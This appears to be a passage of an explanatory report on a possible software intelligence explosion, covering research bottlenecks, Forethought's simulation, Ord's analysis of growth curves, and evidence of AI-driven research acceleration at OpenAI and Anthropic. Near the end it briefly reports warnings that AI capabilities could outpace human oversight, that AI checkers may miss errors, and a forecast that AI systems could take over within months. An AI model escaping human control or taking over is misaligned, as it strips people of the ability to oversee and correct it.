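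This result shows that hard tasks needn't stop an explosion, but it doesn't show that automation will be fast enough. Chan and colleagues say we lack data on which tasks will remain difficult and how much they would limit progress. They mention that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced people can solve in hours or days. Companies could learn more by recording how many hours of human work each improvement still needs. If that number stopped falling while AI systems got better at everything else, the tasks still left to people would be limiting the speed of progress.

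### Training time and parallel research

If every improvement had to wait for a new three-month training run, even a huge AI workforce couldn't produce more than about four generations a year. Post-training can avoid some of this delay, but it is unclear how much.

Eth and Davidson argue that training runs would get shorter. Suppose researchers make training 30 times as efficient. A company could use a factor of three to cut a two-month run to about three weeks, and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. Companies partly choose how long to train, and when progress is very fast, they have a strong reason to finish before the new model is out of date.

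Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration of AI progress. It assumes that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, a company needs a sixth doubling to halve the length of a training run, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

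A second calculation in the same note gives a much longer delay. It starts with full automation and a training run of 100 days, and splits the company's compute equally between research and retraining. In one version, the time until the equations reach infinity rises from about 5 months to 16 months. With an initial run of 30 days, it rises to only 10 months. The 20% figure assumes that companies have already shortened their runs as automation advanced, while the longer delays apply if full automation arrives suddenly. Both calculations use simple models, and the delay in the first could be much longer if companies can't divide training among enough chips.

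Research may also be hard to divide among many researchers. A manufacturer that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by doing the same things twice. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the output. Two teams might make the same discovery, and the second copy would be mostly worthless. To benefit from a larger workforce, a company has to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results.

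Research fields have usually grown slowly enough for researchers to learn how to use new people. An automated workforce could grow a hundredfold before anyone had worked out how to organise it. But AI systems could improve the organisation of research, and tools that coordinate teams of AI agents already let one project use more compute at once. Faster thinking would avoid part of the problem, because one researcher working at ten times the speed doesn't duplicate anyone else's work. A company could measure how much this problem limits progress by giving similar projects very different numbers of agents.

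### Comparing the bottlenecks

Many remedies for these bottlenecks use the same chips. Generating training data and retraining models more often both leave less compute for experiments, so bottlenecks that look mild on their own could be severe together. The table rates each bottleneck for an explosion driven by software alone.

| Bottleneck | Likely strength | Certainty | What would show that it is binding |
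|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | Could end the acceleration, early or late | Low, because the main estimates conflict | More AI labour barely speeds up progress until the company adds chips |
| Training data | Probably a delay, but could postpone full automation | Low to moderate, because the case is mostly theoretical | Models improve on checkable problems but not at research judgement, or data costs rise with every generation |
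| Tasks that resist automation | Severe if automation stalls, mild if it keeps advancing quickly | Low, because data on the remaining tasks are lacking | Human hours per improvement stop falling while AI systems get better at the rest |
| Training time | Probably a delay, from about 20% to threefold in simple models | Moderate on direction, low on size | Runs stay near three months although training becomes more efficient |
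| Parallel research | Unknown, and greatest if the workforce grows suddenly | Low | Ten times as many agents finish a project hardly any sooner |

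## How to estimate its speed, shape and size

If r is above 1, the time planners will have depends on r, how fast research is moving when the acceleration starts, and how much room software has left to improve. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden combine these quantities in a simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Ord finds that the shape of the growth curve depends heavily on how long each round of improvement takes.

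### A simulation with four unknowns

The simulation starts when a company fully automates its AI research. Forethought assumes that the company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. Forethought also assumes that the company's stock of chips stays the same and that nobody pauses the work to check whether it is safe or legal.

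A program then repeats a single step. Software doubles, the doubling adds research labour, and a formula gives the time until the next doubling:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the one before. Here r already includes a discount for the compute needed for experiments. The diminishing returns to parallel labour are captured by p, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when a company doubles the number of researchers working side by side. After each doubling, the program lowers r by a fixed amount, so r reaches zero when software hits its limit.

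Forethought counts the results in years of total AI progress at the recent pace. It assumes that half of that progress came from software and half from compute, so six years' worth of software progress counts as three years of total progress. It also assumes that software recently doubled every three months, so a year of total progress equals eight software doublings.

The table gives Forethought's ranges. The last two columns show the progress the formula gives for the first year when one quantity is at the bottom or top of its range and the others are at their medians.

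| Quantity | Range | Median | Years of progress, low end | Years of progress, high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 11 (the limit) |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 years of progress | 11 years | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

With all four quantities at their medians, the first year brings about 4.4 years of progress. Most of this comes from the initial speed-up, because software that improves eight times as fast for a year produces four years of total progress without any acceleration. The acceleration adds little because it ends when software has covered only a sixth of the distance to its limit. By then, r has fallen from 1.2 to 1, and progress starts to slow.

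Forethought turned the ranges into probabilities by running the simulation many times with values drawn at random. In 57% of the runs, at least three years of progress took place within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years of progress did. Within four months, the figures were 41% and 12%. Three years of progress separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT, and another three separated that version from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in late 2024.

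Making three years of progress in one requires little more than a good initial speed-up. Making ten years of progress in one also requires r to stay high for a long time and the limits of software to be at least ten years of progress away. The 18% estimate therefore depends much more on where those limits are, which Forethought considers especially uncertain.

### How good the inputs are

The estimates of the initial speed-up rest largely on opinion. In one survey, five AI researchers guessed how much faster overall progress would be with this much AI labour. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. If all of the gain comes from software, software progress would be about ten times as fast. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, the figure for software rose to 28. In a simple economic formula, having 30 times as many researchers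 makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Forethought chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements.

The simulation also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so a shortage of compute never caps the pace of progress. The sceptics' elasticity of 0.7 implies that research effort could rise only about sixfold. In that case, even the median speed-up of 8 could not be reached unless doubling research effort more than doubles the pace of progress.

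Forethought estimates the distance to the limits by starting from human learning. By one estimate, a person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 calculations. If training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28, AI training would have to become 10,000 times as efficient to match a person. Forethought widens this to a range of 100 to a million times.

People are probably far from the limit too. The brain sees very little data for its size by AI developers' standards, and correcting this might make learning 10 to 100,000 times as efficient. Human experts also spend only a small part of their lives studying their field, often from mediocre material. Signals travel slowly through the brain, and people have to coordinate through language. Forethought multiplies guesses for these and other factors and gets a further gain of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). It then lowers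 the upper estimate to 10 orders of magnitude in case it has counted some gains twice.

Together, these steps leave room for gains of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Forethought treats each order of magnitude as a year of progress. The largest measured gains are much smaller. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold, or just under three orders of magnitude, over seven years.

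Two variants of the simulation give similar chances of three years of progress in one year. If the company has to use some of its software gains to shorten training runs, that chance stays at 57%, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year is 19%. If automation builds up over five years, the chances are 59% and 32%. The higher chance of ten years is only weak evidence that gradual automation makes an explosion larger, because Forethought also raised r and the distance to the limits for this variant.

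Forethought describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the specific numbers. It trusts the broader conclusion that progress could easily be more than three times as fast over a year, might be more than ten times as fast, and won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works. Some forecasts are less cautious. For example, Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* predicts that automated researchers will make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. In Forethought's units, that is about five years of total progress, slightly more than Forethought's median case.

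### Three kinds of growth

Growth that keeps speeding up doesn't have to reach infinity. Ord separates three kinds of growth, which differ in how strongly a system's capability, A, affects the rate at which it improves:

| Growth | Equation | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dA/dt = kA | A = A₀ × e^(kt) |
| Faster than exponential, but always finite | dA/dt = kA × ln A | A = A₀^(e^(kt)) |
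| Infinite in finite time | dA/dt = kA² | A = A₀ ÷ (1 − kA₀t) |

A₀ is the starting level and k is a constant. In exponential growth, capability rises by the same percentage every year. In the other two cases the percentage keeps rising, but only the last curve reaches infinity at a particular date, when kA₀t equals 1.

The middle case is easy to miss because economists usually write the rate of improvement as a power of A. A power of exactly 1 makes A grow exponentially, and any higher power makes it reach infinity in finite time, so no power produces the middle case. In Ord's example of how it could arise, A is the number of AI researchers, and each one benefits slightly from the others' work, so that individual productivity rises with the logarithm of the total. Total progress is then proportional to A × ln A.

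Early data might not distinguish the two faster kinds. Suppose all three curves start at 2 and initially grow at the same rate.

| Time | Exponential | Faster, but always finite | Infinite in finite time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 1 year | 4.0 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 1.4 years | 5.3 | 17 | 68 |
| 2 years | 8.0 | 168 | already infinite |

After a year, the two faster curves are almost the same, with the one that never reaches infinity slightly ahead. The other reaches infinity less than six months later. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out growth to infinity without strong assumptions about the equation. Measured returns are still evidence, but only about the range that researchers have observed.

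### Why the length of a round matters

These equations assume that improvement is continuous, with each small gain immediately helping to produce the next. Real AI systems improve in rounds, and an improvement can't speed up research until its round ends. The length of a round is called the generation time.

If every round takes three months, capability can't become infinite in finite time. Only 40 rounds fit into ten years, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. This holds even if each round squares the system's capability or increases it by more than that. A minimum time per round has the same effect, because it also limits how many rounds can finish by any given date.

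Ord's theorem states what growth to infinity requires. Write Tₙ for the length of round n and ΔAₙ for the improvement it brings. Capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ = ∞

Infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and the sum of their improvements must also be infinite.

Suppose round n takes 1/n of a year, so the rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. The total time grows without limit as rounds are added, so capability is finite at every date, even if each round multiplies it enormously. If round n instead takes 1/n² of a year, infinitely many rounds fit into about 20 months, and capability reaches infinity in that time even if every round adds the same small amount.

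The generation time is different from the doubling time in Forethought's simulation. A two-month round that quadruples capability has the same doubling time as a one-month round that doubles it. If each round multiplies capability by more than the last, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Growth is then faster than exponential, but capability never becomes infinite.

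This casts doubt on the most extreme runs of the simulation. With r at 3.6 and the other quantities at their medians, software doubles in about 20 minutes at its fastest. That is possible only if rounds become extremely short or a single round brings a huge number of doublings. The variant with retraining partly accounts for this, but it still lets training runs shrink with no fixed minimum length.

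### Solomonoff's example, with and without a minimum

Ord illustrates the theorem with a simplified version of Solomonoff's argument. Suppose AI researchers design faster computers, which make the researchers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The next takes one year because the researchers now work twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The doubling times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, so speed reaches infinity at the end of the fourth year.

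Now suppose that each doubling takes at least three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make the new chips. The table shows the researchers' speed as a multiple of their starting speed.

| Years from the start | No minimum | Three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

The two cases are identical for the first three years and nine months. After that, the minimum keeps speed from becoming infinite, but speed still increases sixteenfold every year.

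Solomonoff's own calculation used continuous equations and included money. In these equations, c is the size of the combined human and AI research community, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is yearly spending on AI researchers:

dc/dt = R × x and d(ln x)/dt = k × c

He measured c and x relative to their starting values and set k so that the price of computing would halve every four years if the community stayed the same size. An R of 1 means spending enough each year, at the starting price, to add AI researchers equal to the whole human community. At that level of spending, the equations reach infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of the spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth 21.5 years. In this model, cutting spending a hundredfold makes the explosion take less than five times as long, because cheaper computing eventually makes up for the smaller budget.

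### Where growth slows down

Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can make the generation time arbitrarily short. Some feedback loops take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software that gives it tools and instructions. But these loops improve only a small part of AI research, and would probably stop producing gains if the model stayed the same. Better methods for the main training run take months to produce results, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making equipment could take decades.

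If the generation time reaches a minimum while each round still improves AI by a constant percentage, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace that human researchers set. As AI systems take over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling. If each round adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, capability rises in a steep straight line during the fast phase.

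The ceiling could lie at very different heights:

- The first AI systems to automate research may have weaknesses that stop further progress early, or later systems may become too large and complex to keep improving.
- Training data may lack information about some kinds of work, especially knowledge that people find hard to put into words.
- Even the best possible neural network may be far less capable than some other kind of algorithm running on the same chips.
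- Silicon chips may reach their limits long before computing in general does.
- The solar system has a finite amount of energy and matter, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict some chaotic systems.

Forethought's range of 6 to 16 years of progress covers only what better software could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. An explosion that reached this ceiling could start again with more or better chips. But an explosion could also stop well before the ceiling, so forecasters have no good reason to assume that it would end with an AI system that knows almost everything. The level at which it ends might depend on its chips, data and starting systems.

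### Why the measure matters

The shape of a growth curve also depends on the measure used. Chess programs have improved in a roughly straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct, and no fact about chess makes either one the true rate of progress.

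Taking a logarithm can make faster-than-exponential growth look slower, but if a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. Other measures can become infinite even when nothing extraordinary has happened.

Suppose an AI system makes one mistake every ten hours, and its error rate falls steadily to zero over ten months. After five months it makes one mistake every 20 hours, and after nine months one every 100 hours. A week before the end of the tenth month, the average time between mistakes is more than 400 hours, and then it becomes infinite. This means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on this kind of task. It may still be unable to do harder tasks, and another system may do the original tasks with much less compute.

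Ord says the same problem affects the time horizon, a popular measure from the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, however long they were, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience, neither of which the test measures.

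Effective compute is a broader measure with a similar weakness. Even with unlimited effective compute, an AI system might do worse than people in fields where nobody can score the results automatically. When Forethought counts ten years of progress, it assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep adding as much capability as it has in recent years. Ten years of progress by this measure could therefore bring much less than ten years of improvement in areas such as long-term planning or judging which research to pursue.

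### Ranges for planning

A reasonable range to plan for is about one to ten years of progress in the first year after full automation, with around four in the middle. The low end describes an initial burst that soon fades, and the high end is unlikely but too plausible to ignore. These figures leave out growth in the stock of chips, which would add to progress, and delays for safety or legal checks, which would reduce it.

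Retraining makes an explosion of only a few weeks less likely. In Forethought's calculations, the explosion took more than seven months even when training runs initially lasted only 30 days, except under very extreme assumptions. If AI progress were three times as fast as today, AI would advance as much during a three-month safety evaluation as it now does in nine months. At ten times today's pace, it would advance as much as it now does in two and a half years.

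Planners can already track two of the most important parameters. The speed-up from partial automation is an early indication of how large the initial speed-up will be, and changes in r show whether the gains are likely to fade. Generation time has to be measured separately, and Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report it, especially for the main training run and for post-training on problems with checkable answers. The chance of ten years of progress in one year depends heavily on the distance to the limits of software, which nobody can measure directly in advance.

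## How to tell whether it has begun

AI is probably already speeding up AI research at one frontier developer. In November 2026, outside evaluators estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until late 2025, mostly because of AI. That is slower than an intelligence explosion, which would bring years of progress in months. But both an explosion and a speed-up that soon fades might look like this at first.

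Six questions help to tell the two apart:

1. How much do researchers use AI?
2. Which research tasks can it complete?
3. How much more research do people get done with it?
4. How fast are AI capabilities rising?
5. How much of any speed-up comes from more compute, more staff or other causes?
6. Would the speed-up continue if those inputs stopped growing?

A large rise at one step may not carry over to the next. A company can run more AI agents that achieve little, and agents can complete tasks that weren't slowing research down. Even if researchers become more productive, progress may not speed up, because new ideas are getting harder to find. Developers mostly publish figures on the first two questions, but the case for an explosion depends on the last two.

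### How much AI does inside the companies

The podcaster Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, "leads" means that Claude does the main part of the work under human supervision. AI played a substantial role in more than 90% of Anthropic's research, but the company had recorded no case of AI developing a new model entirely by itself.

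A measure like this can jump when the underlying change is small. If Claude's share of the work on each of many tasks rose from 45% to 55%, Claude would go from leading none of them to leading all of them.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", which the company defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a November update with the same title, OpenAI estimated that the share of tasks agents finish on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

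The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Such a change could raise the overall success rate a lot even if the agents did not improve. For example, if agents succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and researchers delegate only these two kinds, the overall rate rises from 36% to 47% when monitoring grows from a fifth to two-fifths of the total.

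Researchers' use of agents has grown much faster than the agents' success. In October, each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day. These figures measure effort and spending, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than either.

Where research ideas come from may be a better guide to how close AI is to replacing researchers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and its staff credited people with the core ideas behind the model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers on the main training run said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers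 in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

### How much more research people get done

Productivity is harder to measure because nobody can watch the same team do the same work without AI. Most estimates therefore come from asking people. In a survey published in May by the research organisation METR (2026), the median participant thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR expects speed figures to overstate the gain in value, and sees some reasons to doubt the size of both estimates.

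Anthropic staff give much higher figures. In informal polls, those using its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, its wording and the lack of detail in its questions.

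Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict reading of an earlier claim of a fourfold gain in productivity. AI would have to be as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. The author considered this very unlikely.

In a more revealing question for its November report, OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as much as the full team without agents, agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. These answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, but people may think harder about a loss than about a multiple. The figure of 1.7 is also close to the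 result of METR's survey and far below 12.

Counting output avoids relying on opinions but creates other problems. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He infers that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. The inference assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as before. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold rise in code represents only a fourfold rise in work done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

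Based on these estimates, a gain of about 1.5 to 2 times is plausible for a typical researcher, with a larger gain at the companies that use AI most heavily. None of the estimates shows how much faster the models are improving.

### How fast capabilities rise

METR's time horizon rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, so very different models can be compared on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR built the original version from three sets of tasks, ranging from steps that take a software developer a few seconds to research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours.

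The horizon depends heavily on how reliably a model has to succeed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model, from late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability. At 80%, its horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. METR's range for the 50% figure extended past 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. The measure is least certain for the newest models because few test tasks are long enough to challenge them.

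Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. It can track progress for longer than any single test because it includes harder benchmarks that can still measure gains after models master the easy ones. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If the two versions are comparable, OpenAI's recent pace is only about 17% above Epoch's longer trend.

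Both measures favour work that someone can specify and check. A model could gain many points by getting better at coding and mathematics while barely improving at deciding which experiment to run.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks inside the company between August and October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to the website Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

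METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index to compare the period since October 2025 with the preceding year and a half. Scores grew 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

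The result depends on how the data are analysed. Other reasonable methods gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make its later progress look too fast, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's caveat that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the long-run pace was a quarter higher than in the comparison period, a speed-up of 1.9 shrinks to about 1.5.

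METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If software and compute each used to provide half of all progress, as Forethought assumes in its simulation, and compute still contributes as much as before, software must have improved roughly 2.8 times as fast to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for overall progress would mean software improved between 1.6 and 5 times as fast. But chips are also used for experiments, and more compute for those could also have sped up software progress.

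METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but stresses that this estimate is uncertain. If the pace has doubled, the estimate implies that Anthropic would have been about 20% faster than before even without AI's help. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mainly assists people and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that this would soon change.

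Anthropic's own statements were more cautious. In August it told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, thought this more likely too high than too low, and still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

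The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and its documentation for Haiku gave about 1.7. Anthropic did not claim a doubling. METR's figure is higher, close to a doubling, because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The estimates therefore conflict less than the headlines suggest.

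Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to determine.

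Even METR and Anthropic researchers with access to the data were unsure how to interpret much of it. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail.

### Whether the speed-up could sustain itself

A doubling of pace doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would if each one-point gain on the Epoch index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%, an effect that companies could measure. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate very roughly that each point has added about 9% since coding agents came out.

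As a simplified example of where such a threshold comes from, suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds five points to the index and makes the next improvements twice as hard to find. Research productivity then has to double with every five-point rise in the index just to keep software improving at the same rate.

| Productivity gain per point | Productivity after five points | Rate of software progress afterwards |
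|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.54 times | 0.77 times |
| 15% | 2.01 times | about the same |
| 20% | 2.49 times | 1.24 times |

The example's round numbers reproduce the 15% threshold and correspond to an r of 1. If r were 1.4, the threshold would fall to about 10%, barely above the estimate of 9%. If r were 0.8, it would rise to about 19%. The uncertainty about r described in earlier sections therefore makes this test uncertain too.

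Growing compute can make software progress accelerate even when the feedback loop is too weak to sustain the acceleration by itself. Suppose the index rises by 14 points in a year, half from better software and half from more compute, and each point adds 9% to productivity. Productivity rises 3.3-fold. The seven points of software progress make new ideas only about 2.6 times as hard to find, so software ends the year improving 27% faster than at the start. With fixed compute, the same software gains would have raised productivity only 1.8-fold, and software progress would have slowed by about 30%.

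Cunningham and colleagues published their estimate in September, before METR's assessment. They already thought the gain per point was rising, and METR's finding makes it more likely that the gain is now above their 9%. The finding doesn't show that the gain has reached 15%, because METR's public estimate gives only the change in pace and not how much research productivity rose for each point gained.

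The staff polls leave out too much to show whether the threshold has been passed. Anthropic employees reported about twice the productivity gain in October that they had reported a few months earlier. Suppose the interval was four months and the answers were accurate. If the index rose at 14 points a year, productivity doubled over about 4.7 points, a gain of 16% per point, which is just above the threshold. If the index rose 1.9 times as fast, productivity doubled over about 8.9 points, a gain of 8% per point, which is below it. METR also doesn't trust the answers.

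A company could settle more of this by tracking research output and index points for each internal model, along with its spending on staff, experiments and AI agents. Until companies publish these figures, the most defensible reading is that the feedback is strong and growing, but that outsiders cannot tell whether it has crossed the threshold.

### Warnings and forecasts

The British government's AI Security Institute gave a similar assessment in a letter of 30 November 2026 to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. The prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", it wrote, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. 10 Downing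 Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter.

According to the fullest account, by Inc. Russia, the institute drew on three years of its own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent groups. It thought AI-driven research could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. Shortages of compute or training data, or AI systems' inability to interpret ambiguous results, could slow this down. Because many of the figures come from the developers, the letter is an informed judgement and adds little new measurement.

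The institute also warned that partial automation could cause trouble before AI replaces researchers. If AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them. Mistakes that those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

Several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's assessment. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI system that can take over AI research, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Eli Lifland, one of its members, had previously put the median date at around 2030. Members give a 35–65% chance that AI systems able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They calculate that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of their scenario if METR is right. thezvi, who collected these forecasts,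 puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%.

Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay defended a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon. He thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Patel expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have guessed that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

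Patel starts with mathematics, where AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but by late 2026 were producing results that top mathematicians had sought for decades. Ord objects that there is very little evidence these systems can ask powerful questions or find new fields of inquiry. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly care whether a method works. He argues that many advances came from persistently testing combinations of existing ideas, which is what current systems do best.

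The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a computer can check a formal proof with little compute, while testing a new training method may take a lot of compute and several weeks. A method that works in a small model may also fail in a large one. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at choosing which ideas to test, though one of them wasn't at all sure this would last.

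The three new forecasts are also not fully independent. The AI Futures Project names METR's report as the biggest influence on its change of view, and Patel cites the report too. If the doubling is an artefact of the index or of a slow comparison period, these forecasts will be wrong for the same reason. The reason to take them seriously is that they agree on a risk in 2027, which would leave governments and companies little time to prepare.

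### False alarms and missed onsets

Measurements of AI progress can show an acceleration even if no company is speeding up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives an example from revenue. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Suppose the slower company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while the other grows tenfold. Total revenue then grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Similarly, the best score on a capabilities index can start rising faster when a company that was already improving faster takes the lead.

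A new method can also cause a burst of progress that ends when companies have fully adopted it. *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons had begun growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute, because a company can raise that share from 1% to 10% much more easily than from 10% to 100%. During such a false alarm, agent use, coding output and benchmark scores might all rise for a year or more, and then progress would slow again while AI use kept growing.

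The opposite mistake, missing an acceleration, is easier to make from outside AI companies, because they increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. Three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October helped to reveal the acceleration that METR found. Someone who looked only at public models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress hadn't changed.

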